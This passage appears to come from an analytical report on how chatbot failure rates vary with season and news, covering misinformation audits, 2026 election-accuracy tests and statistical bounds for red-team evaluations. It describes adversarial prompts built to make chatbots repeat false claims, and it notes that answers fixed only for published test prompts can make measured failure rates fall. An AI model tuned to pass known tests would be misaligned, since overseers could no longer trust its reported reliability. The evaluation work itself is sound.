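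Emergency departments record a narrower group, and young people's visits follow the school year. In *Seasonal Trends in Emergency Department Visits and Hospitalizations for Suicidality*, Kim, Krause and Lane (2023) studied insurance claims from 2016 to 2021 for Americans aged 10 to 18. Excluding the disrupted year of 2020, visits and admissions for suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 15% more common in April than in January, 24% more common in October and 37% less common in July, which put the July rate at about half of October's.

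Some of that summer fall could come from fewer referrals, because teachers and school counsellors often refer children for care. Death records suggest that referrals don't fully explain it. Hansen, Sabia and Schaller (2022), in *In-Person Schooling and Youth Suicide*, found that suicides among Americans aged 12 to 18 were also lowest in summer between 1990 and 2019. Suicides rose in August in areas where school began in early August, but not until September in areas where it began in September. This comparison separates the school calendar from the weather, much as the comparison of countries does for coursework. It does not show that school is the only cause of any death, since suicide usually has several contributing causes.

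### Applying these records to chatbots

The indirect records show different yearly cycles. American mental health searches peak in winter, while young people's emergency visits peak in April and October. A developer who used searches to adjust a January test might expect less suicide-related traffic in April, while one who used emergency visits might expect more.

Helpline calls and hospital visits for suicidality also moved in opposite directions in spring 2020. Calls rose, but in the American claims data April and May had the year's lowest rates of emergency visits and admissions for suicidality. School closures may have eased some pressures on children while increasing loneliness among adults. Families also avoided hospitals for fear of infection. A chatbot was no harder to reach during a lockdown than before, so its traffic could have followed the trend in helpline calls, the trend in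 hospital visits or neither.

Google's attempt to estimate influenza from searches shows the risk of relying on one proxy. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the system at one point predicted more than twice the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that American health authorities recorded. Changes to Google's search service probably contributed to the error. A chatbot's traffic similarly depends on product changes and news coverage, as well as on how many people are ill.

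People who use chatbots for mental health advice also differ from those in the emergency study. About one in eight Americans aged 12 to 21 uses chatbots this way, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025). Use is most common from 18 to 21, mostly above the age range of the emergency study. Girls made about two-thirds of the visits in that study, whereas *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* found that American adults who used language models for mental health were more likely than others to be male.

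Some people who use chatbots for emotional support also receive professional care. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people who had used AI for this purpose. Their average age was 38, just over half had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71.3% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. The sample may not represent everyone who seeks such support. Users who see a therapist could send more requests when the therapist is on holiday, even if the number of people in distress stays the same.

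An increase in distress may also produce a much smaller increase in requests. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) found that mental health made up 5.7% of conversations for participants with at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 3.1% for the others. If the proportion of users with such symptoms rose from 20% to 30% in winter, the share of conversations about mental health would rise only from 3.62% to 3.88%, or about 7%, assuming that each group kept the same habits and everyone had equally many conversations. Requests from people in crisis could rise more, because the two groups may differ more in how often they make such requests.

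### Counts and shares over a summer

Even a reliable forecast of the number of self-harm requests would not be enough to predict their share of all requests, which also depends on how much total traffic falls when students take their coursework elsewhere or stop it for the summer. The figures below are invented. In October, a chatbot receives one million requests, of which 500 concern self-harm (200 from students and 300 from everyone else). In July, total requests fall by 20%, and the table gives three possibilities for students' self-harm requests.

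| Month and change in students' self-harm requests | All requests | Self-harm requests | Self-harm requests per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 1,000,000 | 500 | 50 |
| July, down by a quarter | 800,000 | 450 | 56 |
| July, down by half | 800,000 | 400 | 50 |
| July, down by three-quarters | 800,000 | 350 | 44 |

The share of self-harm requests rises if they fall by a smaller proportion than all requests, and it stays level if both fall by the same proportion. The emergency visits might suggest that students' self-harm requests halve. That leaves the share unchanged here only because students make 40% of these requests. If they made 80%, the same halving would lower the share from 50 to 37.5 per 100,000.

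Suppose 2% of replies to self-harm requests are unsafe in both months, and this kind of failure never occurs in replies to other requests. In the first July case, the number of unsafe replies falls from 10 to 9, but the failure rate across all traffic rises from 1 to about 1.1 per 100,000 requests.

The share of users who have self-harm conversations can move differently from self-harm's share of requests, because a student who stops sending homework questions but still writes to the chatbot once a week remains a weekly user. If the number of weekly users falls by only 5% in July and the number of people having self-harm conversations falls by 10%, those people's share of users falls by about 5%, while self-harm's share of requests rises by 12.5%.

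## Tests of whether failures per request rise

The calendar and the news change what people ask a model. They may also make it fail more often on the same kind of request, but finding out requires testing its answers repeatedly.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and catalogues false claims, has run such tests since July 2024. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in 28.49% of responses and gave no answer in 11.51% in June 2025, the month of the Israel-Iran war and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers. Talbot and Olson blamed the surge of breaking news, when reliable information was often scarce or late.

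### NewsGuard's monthly series

For each edition, NewsGuard picks ten false claims spreading online and writes three prompts about each: one that is neutral, one that assumes the claim is true, and one meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Analysts then record whether the chatbot refuted the claim, repeated it or gave no answer. Because a third of the prompts imitate someone acting in bad faith, the results do not estimate how often ordinary users receive false answers.

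The series began with NewsGuard's *Top AI models collectively repeat misinformation 30% of the time* (2024). The table lists eleven editions of the standard test. Its last column shows false answers as a share of all answers, excluding non-responses.

| Edition | Repeated the false claim | No answer | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 26% |
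| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 23% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 31% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 32% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 51% |
| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 35% |
| April 2025 | 28% | 13% | 33% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 35% |

NewsGuard used different designs in two other editions, testing seven languages in January 2025 and claims from Pravda, a Russian disinformation network, in May 2025.

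The rate in June 2025 was barely above the eleven-edition average of about 27%. It was higher than July's, about the same as April's and lower than August's. The rate in November 2024, the month of the American presidential election, was only 2 points above October's. The highest rate came in December, after the election, but the peak was brief. The combined rate of false answers and non-responses fell from 62% in December to 43% for English prompts in January, according to an abstract from the Social Science Research Council.

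Ten claims are also too few to measure a month precisely. Chatbots tend to fail on the same claims, so June's 330 responses are not independent. Six of the 11 chatbots, for example, accepted that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. If the responses were independent, chance would move June's result by about 5 points either way. Suppose that the failure rate varies between claims with a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 20 points. The average over ten claims then has a standard error of 20/√10, or 6.3 points. The difference between two months has a standard error of about 9 points, slightly more than the 8.5-point fall from June to July. The choice of claims could therefore produce most of the variation in the table, where the rates have a standard deviation of 7 points.

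The difficulty of the claims also changes. NewsGuard's *September 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) attributed a modest improvement to the unusually prominent topics of the false claims, which many websites had already debunked. Heavy news coverage may therefore lower the failure rate once corrections are available, although NewsGuard blamed it for a high rate in June 2025.

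The chatbots also changed. NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025) found that the rate of false claims nearly doubled, from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that developers had given chatbots access to the web and made them decline fewer prompts. Among answers given, the false share rose by much less, from 26% to 35%. Even that rise doesn't necessarily mean the chatbots got worse at the questions they already answered, because the full 17-point increase would follow if they gave false answers to 55% of the prompts they had once declined and did no worse on the others.

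NewsGuard later moved to quarterly tests, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) puts the rate at just over 28%, close to the earlier average. The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation* reports that in April 2026, during the Iran war, NewsGuard found a rate of 50% for English prompts to one chatbot, Mistral's Le Chat. That test used only false claims from Russian, Iranian and Chinese sources, so the claims or the choice of chatbot could explain the difference from January without any effect of the war.

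### Election tests in 2026

Three groups tested chatbots on election questions before the American midterms of November 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the nonprofit Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), covers 2,400 responses collected in mid-June. The researchers asked six chatbots 20 questions about each of ten states, in both English and Spanish. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voter questions, and five contained false or misleading claims.

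Twenty-nine percent of the answers to the ordinary English questions were not fully satisfactory. About 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% outdated and 6% inaccurate. The proportion of fully satisfactory answers ranged from 61% for Meta's Muse Spark to 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. ISD chose states partly because they had recently changed their election rules or had lawsuits in progress, so the results do not estimate the national failure rate.

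Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. According to the newsletter Anchor Change, whose author was one of Forum AI's experts, experts judged over 12,500 responses. That total covers all news topics, so the 36% is a share of a smaller set of answers.

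Researchers ran the third test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. They took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them word for word to seven services, including Google's AI search summaries. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, show up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave outdated or inaccurate answers to one question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten.

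Companies disputed some of these findings. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, according to McQue's NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The nonprofit said it got comparable results through the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that OpenAI also objected to parts of the findings.

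In date order, the results seem to show chatbots improving as the election approached:

| Test | Date | Services | Standard for a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Law | Reported in May | 4 | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| ISD, by de la Fuente and colleagues | Mid-June | 6 | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | October | 7 | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |

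Much of the apparent improvement comes from differences in definition. ISD's 29% rate includes incomplete answers, and without them it drops to 12%, slightly below the October test's 13.9%. The similar rates do not show that accuracy stayed the same, because ISD concentrated on states with recent rule changes and the October test followed close races across the country.

The choice of services also affects the averages. If each of the seven services supplied the same number of answers in October, leaving out Claude would cut the failure rate from 13.9% to about 10.7%. A test of a different set of chatbots could produce a rate several points higher or lower, even in the same week and on the same questions. The percentages are therefore not a valid basis for ranking the tests by severity or the months by risk.

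### Tests with more than one wave

The October figure comes from the second of three planned reports by Innovating for the Public Good. The report's published summary gives no error rate for earlier months, so it does not show whether answers about voting got worse as the election approached.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) compares error rates in two periods. In September and October 2025, researchers collected 497 responses to voter questions and found factual errors in 6.9% of those from Google's AI and 8.2% of those from ChatGPT. In January and February 2026, they found none in 402 responses.

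This improvement is less certain than it looks, because the first wave covered six states and the second only three, and because Google changed its service during the second wave. From about 2 February, many election searches returned a list of links without a written summary. At least 79 of the 402 responses were like this, with nine words of text and no claims about voting that could be wrong. Spot checks suggested that searches on other subjects still produced summaries on the same days.

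An earlier German test kept the models more constant. For AlgorithmWatch's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections* (2024), researchers wrote 512 prompts about three state elections and collected 107,021 answers between 29 July and 12 August 2024. AlgorithmWatch found that about 30% of answers from GPT-3.5 and 14% from GPT-4o were inaccurate in both election periods it studied. This suggests that the failure rate was stable from one election to another, but the study had no quiet period for comparison, so it cannot show whether an election raises the rate.

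### Events after the training cutoff

A model is trained on text collected up to a certain date, its training cutoff. Unless it can search the web, it has no information about later events. An answer that was right in spring can therefore be wrong by June, even though the model hasn't changed. After France's snap election exposed this problem in Claude, Anthropic added the cutoff date to the instructions Claude receives with every conversation. The cutoff date could prompt Claude to say that its information was old, but could not supply the new election dates.

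Suppose the model fails on 60% of voting questions about developments after the cutoff and on 5% of other voting questions. If the first group grows from 5% to 40% of voting questions, the failure rate on voting rises from about 8% to 27%. How narrowly the developer defines topics again determines whether this counts as a higher failure rate within a topic or a change in the mix of topics.

Web search reduces this problem but does not remove it. ISD turned search on, yet every chatbot except Gemini gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters whose signatures officials could not verify. A temporary law had changed the deadline from five business days to five calendar days. In 36 responses, DeepSeek's model gave 2025 as the current election cycle. Every chatbot, in at least one of the two languages, missed a 2025 court ruling on Pennsylvania mail ballots.

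Answers without citations are the closest substitute for a 2026 test with search switched off, because the model had probably not searched. De la Fuente and colleagues rated a third of these answers complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish. Across all ordinary questions, 71% of English and 55% of Spanish answers were complete. The gap may overstate the benefit of searching, since models control when they search and may search less often on certain questions. A fair comparison would put each question to the same model with search on and off.

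### False reports that appear before reliable ones

A model that searches the web can still fail if the only reports it finds are false. The false claim about the Chinese cargo plane shows how this can happen. Social media users misread flight-tracking data, and usually reliable newspapers, including The Telegraph, repeated the claim. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots six days after the claim first appeared, when they could find it in those newspapers. Six presented it as fact, although the airline had denied it.

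The British fact-checking charity Full Fact came closer to isolating the effect of a correction. From February 2026, its staff asked several chatbots about a claim just before publishing an article on it, and again afterwards. Over five months, they recorded 33 cases of major errors before publication and six after publication. In one of those six, Grok corrected its original mistake but added that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

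Part of this drop would have happened without any article, because language models can answer the same question differently each time. If a model answers a question wrongly half the time, it will correct half of its recorded errors on a second attempt by chance. But some of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, so the articles did help in those cases. Full Fact does not give the total number of questions asked, so its results are not a failure rate.

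Google and OpenAI objected that Full Fact had tested their models through developer interfaces instead of the products most people use. Google added that the models were out of date and that its current website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI also objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the original images and videos.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites a working paper by Morgan Wack that supports the same explanation. The paper found that inaccurate answers were more common where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones sparse. NPR's own test, in July 2026, used 15 false narratives from the previous seven months or so, and chatbots debunked them about three-quarters of the time. Many of those narratives had circulated for months, so the result is weak evidence of how chatbots perform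 in the first hours after an event.

Early false reports can also change how people word their questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of four leading models on questions about the day's news. The models answered 88% to 96% of the ordinary multiple-choice questions correctly. When researchers inserted one false detail into the questions, accuracy fell to 70% for Grok 4 and 19% for GPT-5.

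Suppose a model fails on 10% of ordinary news questions and 80% of news questions with a false premise. If the share of questions with a false premise rises from 5% to 20% after an attack, the failure rate on news rises from 13.5% to 24%, even though the model has not changed.

### Changes in the service

Heavy demand could raise the failure rate if a company responds by sending requests to a smaller model, shortening the time a model spends on its answer, or searching the web less often. Suppose 65% of answers with search and 33% of those without it are complete, roughly in line with ISD's results. Skipping search for an additional 20% of requests would then lower the share of complete answers by about 6 percentage points.

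The election tests do not show whether failures per request rise. ISD recorded how long each response took, which could reveal an overloaded service, but it collected all its data in mid-June. Innovating for the Public Good combined refusals, errors and missing answers into one figure, which was 14% for one set of English voting questions. A rise in that figure near Election Day could come from busy servers or from a deliberate policy of declining election questions.

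Restrictions on access, such as X's limit on Grok's replies at busy times, are better documented than changes in reply quality. These restrictions affect which requests count toward a failure rate, but not necessarily how good the replies are.

Companies also change their services for reasons unrelated to load, as Google did when it switched to lists of links. Innovating for the Public Good reports another example from October, when chatbots sharply reduced their use of social media as a source. Campaign websites received fewer citations than social media overall, but about two and a half times as many that month. If accuracy changed in October, this shift could be the cause, rather than demand.

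### Designs that could isolate a period effect

A test of whether a period makes failures more common needs the same prompts, grading standard and model version every week. Hagere Yilma, a researcher at the health policy organisation KFF, asked three chatbots about the same 11 false health claims in November 2023, March 2024 and August 2024. But the companies updated their chatbots between rounds, so changes in accuracy could come from the new models.

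Keeping the model version fixed removes that problem, though companies can fairly object that a developer interface differs from their consumer products. Running three versions of the test each week would help to separate the causes:

| Weekly test with the same prompts | What could change the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed model, search off | Changes in the correct answers or in how the company runs the model |
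| Fixed model, search on | The same causes, plus changes in search results |
| Consumer product | All of these, plus model updates and new safeguards |

If failures rise in an election week only when search is on, online information is the likely cause. If they rise only in the consumer product, the company has probably changed something in that product. Researchers would need to update the correct answers whenever a deadline moves, and ask each question several times to average out random variation in the responses.

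Repeating the same prompts also makes the comparison more precise. Let b be the fraction of prompts that the model passes in a quiet week but fails in an election week, and c the fraction for which the reverse happens. The rise in the failure rate is b − c. With n prompts, its standard error is

√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

For example, suppose 500 prompts are repeated in two weeks, with 8% failing only in the second week (b) and 3% failing only in the first (c), so that the failure rate rises from 10% to 15%. The standard error of the increase is about 1.5 points. It would be 2.1 points with 500 different prompts each week, and researchers would need about twice as many of these to match the precision of the repeated prompts. The formula assumes the prompts are independent.

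The prompts must stay private while the test continues. After NPR gave Microsoft a list of searches that had produced bad AI summaries, those searches stopped producing summaries. If a company fixes its answers to published prompts but not to similar ones, the measured failure rate will fall even though most users see no improvement.

A comparison topic would help to detect changes unrelated to the election. If wrong answers about voting rise in the election week while wrong answers about passport rules do not, a general decline in the service is unlikely to be the cause. The topics also need to stay the same across periods. Innovating for the Public Good planned to add questions on election integrity in the final week and on results and legal disputes after the vote, so a higher error rate in those weeks could come from the new questions.

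Fixed prompts cannot cover events that happen after they are written, such as a new war, so a second set must change with the news while the method for writing it stays the same. The Stanford researchers did this for 14 days. Each day they generated 150 questions from that day's reports by six regional BBC services and put them to six chatbots. Of the 12,600 answers, 1,497 (about 12%) were wrong. In over 70% of the wrong answers, the model had failed to find a relevant source or had relied on a different one.

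With 1,050 questions a week, a rise of about 3 percentage points from one week to the next would be distinguishable from chance, even if all six chatbots failed on the same questions. This method misses the hours before reliable reports exist, because every question is based on a published BBC article. Researchers could cover those hours by asking about unconfirmed claims and grading the answers once the facts were known. The Stanford test ended on 22 February 2026, six days before the war with Iran began.

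## Whether to bound the year, each period or each topic

A developer who publishes a failure-rate bound has to choose whether it covers a whole year's traffic, one period's or one topic's. The choice can change the bound several-fold for the same model, and it also changes how many tests the developer needs.

An invented example shows how bounds for the year, each period and each topic relate. A chatbot receives the same number of requests every week. It fails on 1 in 100 requests about a sensitive topic, such as voting, and on 1 in 100,000 of all others. That topic makes up 0.5% of requests for 50 weeks of the year and 2.5% for the two weeks around an election.

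| Period | Share of sensitive topic | Failures per 100,000 requests, sensitive topic | Failures per 100,000 requests, everything else | Failure rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 0.5% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Peak week | 2.5% | 25.0 | 1.0 | 26.0 |
| Whole year | 0.58% | 5.8 | 1.0 | 6.8 |

The failure rate in the two-week peak is 3.8 times the annual rate. But the peak contains only a twenty-sixth of the year's requests, so it accounts for about 15% of the year's failures. At one million requests a week, the chatbot fails about 3,500 times a year, and about 520 of those failures happen in the peak.

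A test spread over the year can easily miss the higher failure rate at the peak. A random sample of 30,000 requests includes about 1,150 from the two peak weeks, and about three times in four, none of those fail. The whole sample contains two failures on average. With two failures, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an annual bound of 21 per 100,000. That bound is correct for the year, since it is about three times the true annual rate, but it is below the peak rate of 26 per 100,000.

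### What an annual bound guarantees about a peak

Let s be a period's share of the year's volume and F(t) its failure rate. The period's failures are part of the year's failures, so s × F(t) cannot exceed F(year). If U is an annual bound and the true annual rate is below it, then

F(t) ≤ F(year)/s ≤ U/s

If the two peak weeks have average volume, s = 2/52 and the limit is 26U. An annual bound of 1 in 10,000 then guarantees only that the peak rate is at most 26 in 10,000, or about 1 in 385. For a single day of average volume, the limit is 365U, or 3.65% at the same annual bound. The limit is tighter for busier periods. If volume doubled in the two peak weeks, s would be 4/54 and the limit would be 13.5U.

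The peak rate reaches U/s only if the annual rate equals U and all the year's failures happen in the peak. This limit is loose, but it requires no assumption about topics. The limits for all periods of the year hold at once because they follow from the same annual bound.

The 26U limit works because the period is part of the tested year. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains that a clean test on one set of requests puts no upper limit on the failure rate in another set that is not part of it. Traffic from next year's election is not part of this year's traffic, so even the 26U limit does not apply to it without a further assumption.

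A much tighter limit follows if the failure rate within each topic stays constant all year. Write w_k(t) for topic k's share in the period, w_k(year) for its share of the whole year's requests, and p_k for its failure rate. Then

F(t) = Σ_k [w_k(t) / w_k(year)] × w_k(year) × p_k ≤ R × F(year)

where R is the largest of the ratios w_k(t)/w_k(year). The sensitive topic's share is 2.5% in the peak and 0.577% over the year, so R is 4.33. The peak rate can then be at most 4.33 × 6.8, or about 29 per 100,000, close to the actual 26.

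The second column of figures below shows what happens if the assumption is wrong and the model fails on 2% of sensitive requests during the peak instead of 1%.

| Failures per 100,000 requests | Constant rates within topics | Sensitive topic fails twice as often in the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Annual rate | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Actual peak rate | 26 | 51 |
| Limit from the change in topic shares (R × annual rate) | 29 | 33 |
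| Limit from the period's volume (annual rate / s) | 176 | 201 |

The limit from topic shares is too low in the second case, while the limit from volume still holds.

The two limits can differ greatly for real traffic. In the earlier estimates for Claude, the tax share on 14 April is about seven times its yearly average. If no other topic's share rises by a larger factor that day, and failure rates within topics do not change, the day's failure rate is at most about seven times the annual rate, compared with a limit of 365 times from volume alone.

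R depends on how narrowly the developer defines topics, and it cannot exceed 1/s. It equals 1/s for a topic that appears only in the period, such as questions about a war that begins and ends within it. Placing those questions in a broad "war" topic lowers R but makes a constant failure rate less plausible, because the questions in the broad topic change once the war begins.

### The cost of bounding every period

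Kaur calculates that a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 requests without a failure, or about 30,000 by the rule of three. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's review has 2,100 prompts, enough for a bound of 1 in 701. Even one annual bound of 1 in 10,000 would therefore take more than 14 times as many prompts.

| Claim (failure rate at most 1 in 10,000) | Requests needed if none fails |
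|---|---|
| Average over the year | 30,000 |
| Each of twelve months, at 95% confidence separately | 360,000 |
| All twelve months together, at 95% confidence | 658,000 |
| All 365 days together, at 95% confidence | 32.5 million |

The third row is higher than the second because each additional bound is another chance to be wrong. Suppose the true failure rate is just above 1 in 10,000 every month. Each month's 30,000 requests then have a 5% chance of passing with no failures, and the chance that at least one month passes is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of bounds, so each month may be wrong only 0.42% of the time. That takes ln(240)/0.0001, or about 54,800 clean requests per month.

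A developer can avoid the correction by making a single claim, that every month's rate is below 1 in 10,000, and only if all 360,000 requests pass. If any month's true rate were above the limit, that month's sample would pass at most 5% of the time. Few developers could use this option, because a model that fails once in 100,000 requests would pass all 360,000 only about 3% of the time, while it would pass the annual test about three-quarters of the time. The numbers in the table are therefore minimums, and a developer who expects a few failures needs more tests.

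Dividing the original 30,000 requests evenly among twelve months leaves 2,500 per month, which gives a bound of 1.2 failures per 1,000 requests for each month with no observed failures. That bound is 20 times the true rate in an ordinary week of the example and more than four times the rate in the peak, so all twelve monthly bounds could be correct without revealing the peak.

Monthly bounds also average over variation within the month. If both peak weeks fall in the same month, that month's failure rate is about 15 per 100,000, but if they straddle two months, each month's rate is about 11. The U/s limit applies within a month as it does within a year, so a monthly bound guarantees only that a fortnight's rate is at most about 2.2 times the bound.

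When a peak's date is known, sampling the peak directly takes far fewer requests than tightening the annual bound. An annual bound U limits the failure rate in a fortnight with share s of the year's traffic to U/s. If s is 1/26, guaranteeing 1 in 10,000 for the fortnight takes an annual bound of 1 in 260,000, or about 780,000 clean requests spread over the year. A direct test of the fortnight needs about 30,000, the same number that the annual test would draw from the fortnight.

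### Requests that fail together

The sample sizes above assume that requests pass or fail independently. A test loses precision when its prompts come in groups that tend to fail together, such as variations on one template or repeated questions about one viral post. The usual correction is the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of requests in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. The correlation is 0 if the requests in a group fail independently and 1 if they all pass or all fail together. A sample of n requests is about as precise as n/D independent ones. Kaur shows that a ρ of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9 for groups of 10 and 3.4 for groups of 25. With groups of 25, the sample is only as precise as about 29% as many independent requests.

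Putting n/D into the rule of three gives only a rough bound. Kaur advises against using n/D with the Clopper–Pearson method, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends methods that represent the groups directly. One is the beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate drawn from a common distribution. For 30,000 clean requests and a ρ of 0.1, this model gives bounds of 1.4 per 10,000 for groups of 10 and 2.0 for groups of 25. The rule of three with n/D gives 1.9 and 3.4. It overstates how much grouping weakens the bound here because the design effect also reflects how many failures accumulate in one group, while whether a sample is clean depends only on whether any group has a failure.

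The developer can't estimate ρ from a clean sample, because there are no failures to correlate, and has to take it from another test or assume an upper limit. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) instead builds an assessor's doubts about independence into the calculation and derives conservative bounds for tests without failures.

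The uncertainty about ρ can be very large. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models each extract official hazard warnings for nine chemicals, ten times per chemical. They put the effective sample size of their 267 usable results between 9 and 267. One of the models, GPT-5-mini, made no errors in 90 attempts. The chemicals were not a random sample, but if they had been, 90 independent tests would bound its failure rate at 3.3%, while nine would bound it at 28%.

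Published results often omit the information needed for this correction. Kaur describes a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not publish the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore bound the failure rate per prompt but not per response, which is the rate users encounter.

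When a tester samples individual requests at random from a period's complete log, each draw is independent of the others, even if the failures in the log are concentrated on a few rumours. This no longer holds if the tester samples whole conversations or applies the result to another period. A test of 30,000 random requests from one election fortnight can bound that fortnight's failure rate precisely, but all 30,000 belong to a single group if the tester wants to predict how the model will perform at the next election.

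### Bounding topics and weighting them by the mix

A developer can instead bound the failure rate within each topic and combine the bounds according to the mix in any period:

F(t) ≤ Σ_k w_k(t) × U_k

where U_k is the upper confidence bound for topic k. One set of tests then covers every period whose topic shares the developer knows, as long as the failure rates within topics stay the same.

The approach comes from software reliability engineering. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) sets out a systematic way to build an operational profile, a numerical description of how people will use a system. The method also gives separate profiles to different system modes. An ordinary week and an election fortnight could be two modes of a chatbot, with different shares for the same topics. The earlier *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality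 and Test Process* (1990) describes a large industrial system whose beta-test results differed from its expected reliability, and attributes the gap to differences in the operational profile.

An example in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Musa and Williams, 2014) shows why a usage profile can be useful on average but misleading in a peak. A system has two operations with ten faults each, and there is time to fix ten faults. Operation A accounts for 90% of use and B for 10%. Dividing the effort equally leaves an average of 5 faults, weighted by use. Dividing it in proportion to use leaves one fault in A and nine in B, for a weighted average of 1.8. But if B rose to 90% of use for two weeks, the second plan's average would be 8.2, while the equal division would still give 5.

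The weighted sum is valid only if all the topic bounds hold together. With K topics, the Bonferroni correction requires each bound to have a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/K. For the 30 topics in Microsoft's Copilot study, each topic with no observed failures would need about 2.1 times as many tests to get the same bound as it would at 95% confidence on its own.

Suppose that the developer in the invented example tests 2,000 sensitive requests and finds 20 failures, and tests 100,000 other requests and finds one. At 97.5% confidence each, the bounds are 1.54% for the sensitive topic and 5.6 per 100,000 for everything else. Weighting them gives:

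| Mix | True failure rate per 100,000 | Combined bound per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week (0.5% sensitive) | 6.0 | 13 |
| Whole year (0.58% sensitive) | 6.8 | 14 |
| Peak week (2.5% sensitive) | 26 | 44 |

If the sensitive topic reached 5% in another year's election, the same tests would give a bound of about 82 per 100,000.

Bishop and Povyakalo derive a tighter combination for tests without any failures. If n_k is the number of clean tests in topic k, the failure rates that remain plausible at 95% confidence must together satisfy, to a close and conservative approximation,

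Σ_k n_k × p_k ≤ ln 20 ≈ 3

The worst case for a new mix assigns all of this allowance to the topic with the largest share relative to its number of tests. The bound is therefore

F(t) ≤ 3 × max_k [w_k(t) / n_k]

provided that the worst topic has at least three tests.

Thirty thousand requests without a failure, with the year's mix of topics, would include about 173 sensitive ones. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula then gives a bound of 10 per 100,000 for an ordinary week and 43 for a peak week. Separate topic bounds with the Bonferroni correction would give 65 for the peak week. The formula's bound is tighter because it treats the topics jointly. If both topics had failure rates near their separate limits, the whole test would be very unlikely to pass, so the formula rules that case out.

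The peak bound is 4.33 times the bound for the year's mix, the same ratio R as before. Bishop and Povyakalo attribute this increase to a loss of relevant tests. Only about 6,900 of the 30,000 test requests fit the peak's mix, including all 173 sensitive ones and about 6,750 others. The remaining tests on other topics do not tighten the peak bound.

Combining topics incorrectly can hide a peak. Bishop and Povyakalo show that Ehrenberger's earlier formula, which squares each class's share, can give bounds that are too low. In the invented example, that formula would give a bound of about 11 per 100,000 for the peak, less than half the true rate.

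The joint method applies only if no test fails, which seriously limits its use for language models. Engineers of nuclear protection systems accept this condition because they correct the software and restart testing after any failure. A chatbot developer usually expects some failures in a large test, and if any occur, needs separate topic bounds or another method that allows for them.

A developer who knows nothing about the future mix can still use the highest topic bound, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest component. In the example, this bound is 1.54% for any mix, about 59 times the true peak rate. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, similarly found that in some cases a maximum failure rate holds for any change of profile. His calculation uses how often each segment of a program's code runs, which has no obvious equivalent for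 topics in a language model.

### Changes in the mix and changes within topics

In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply operational profiles to language models by weighting a model's results on each task by how often users are likely to ask for it. They point out that two earlier statistical frameworks for testing language models implicitly treat the test data as representative of use.

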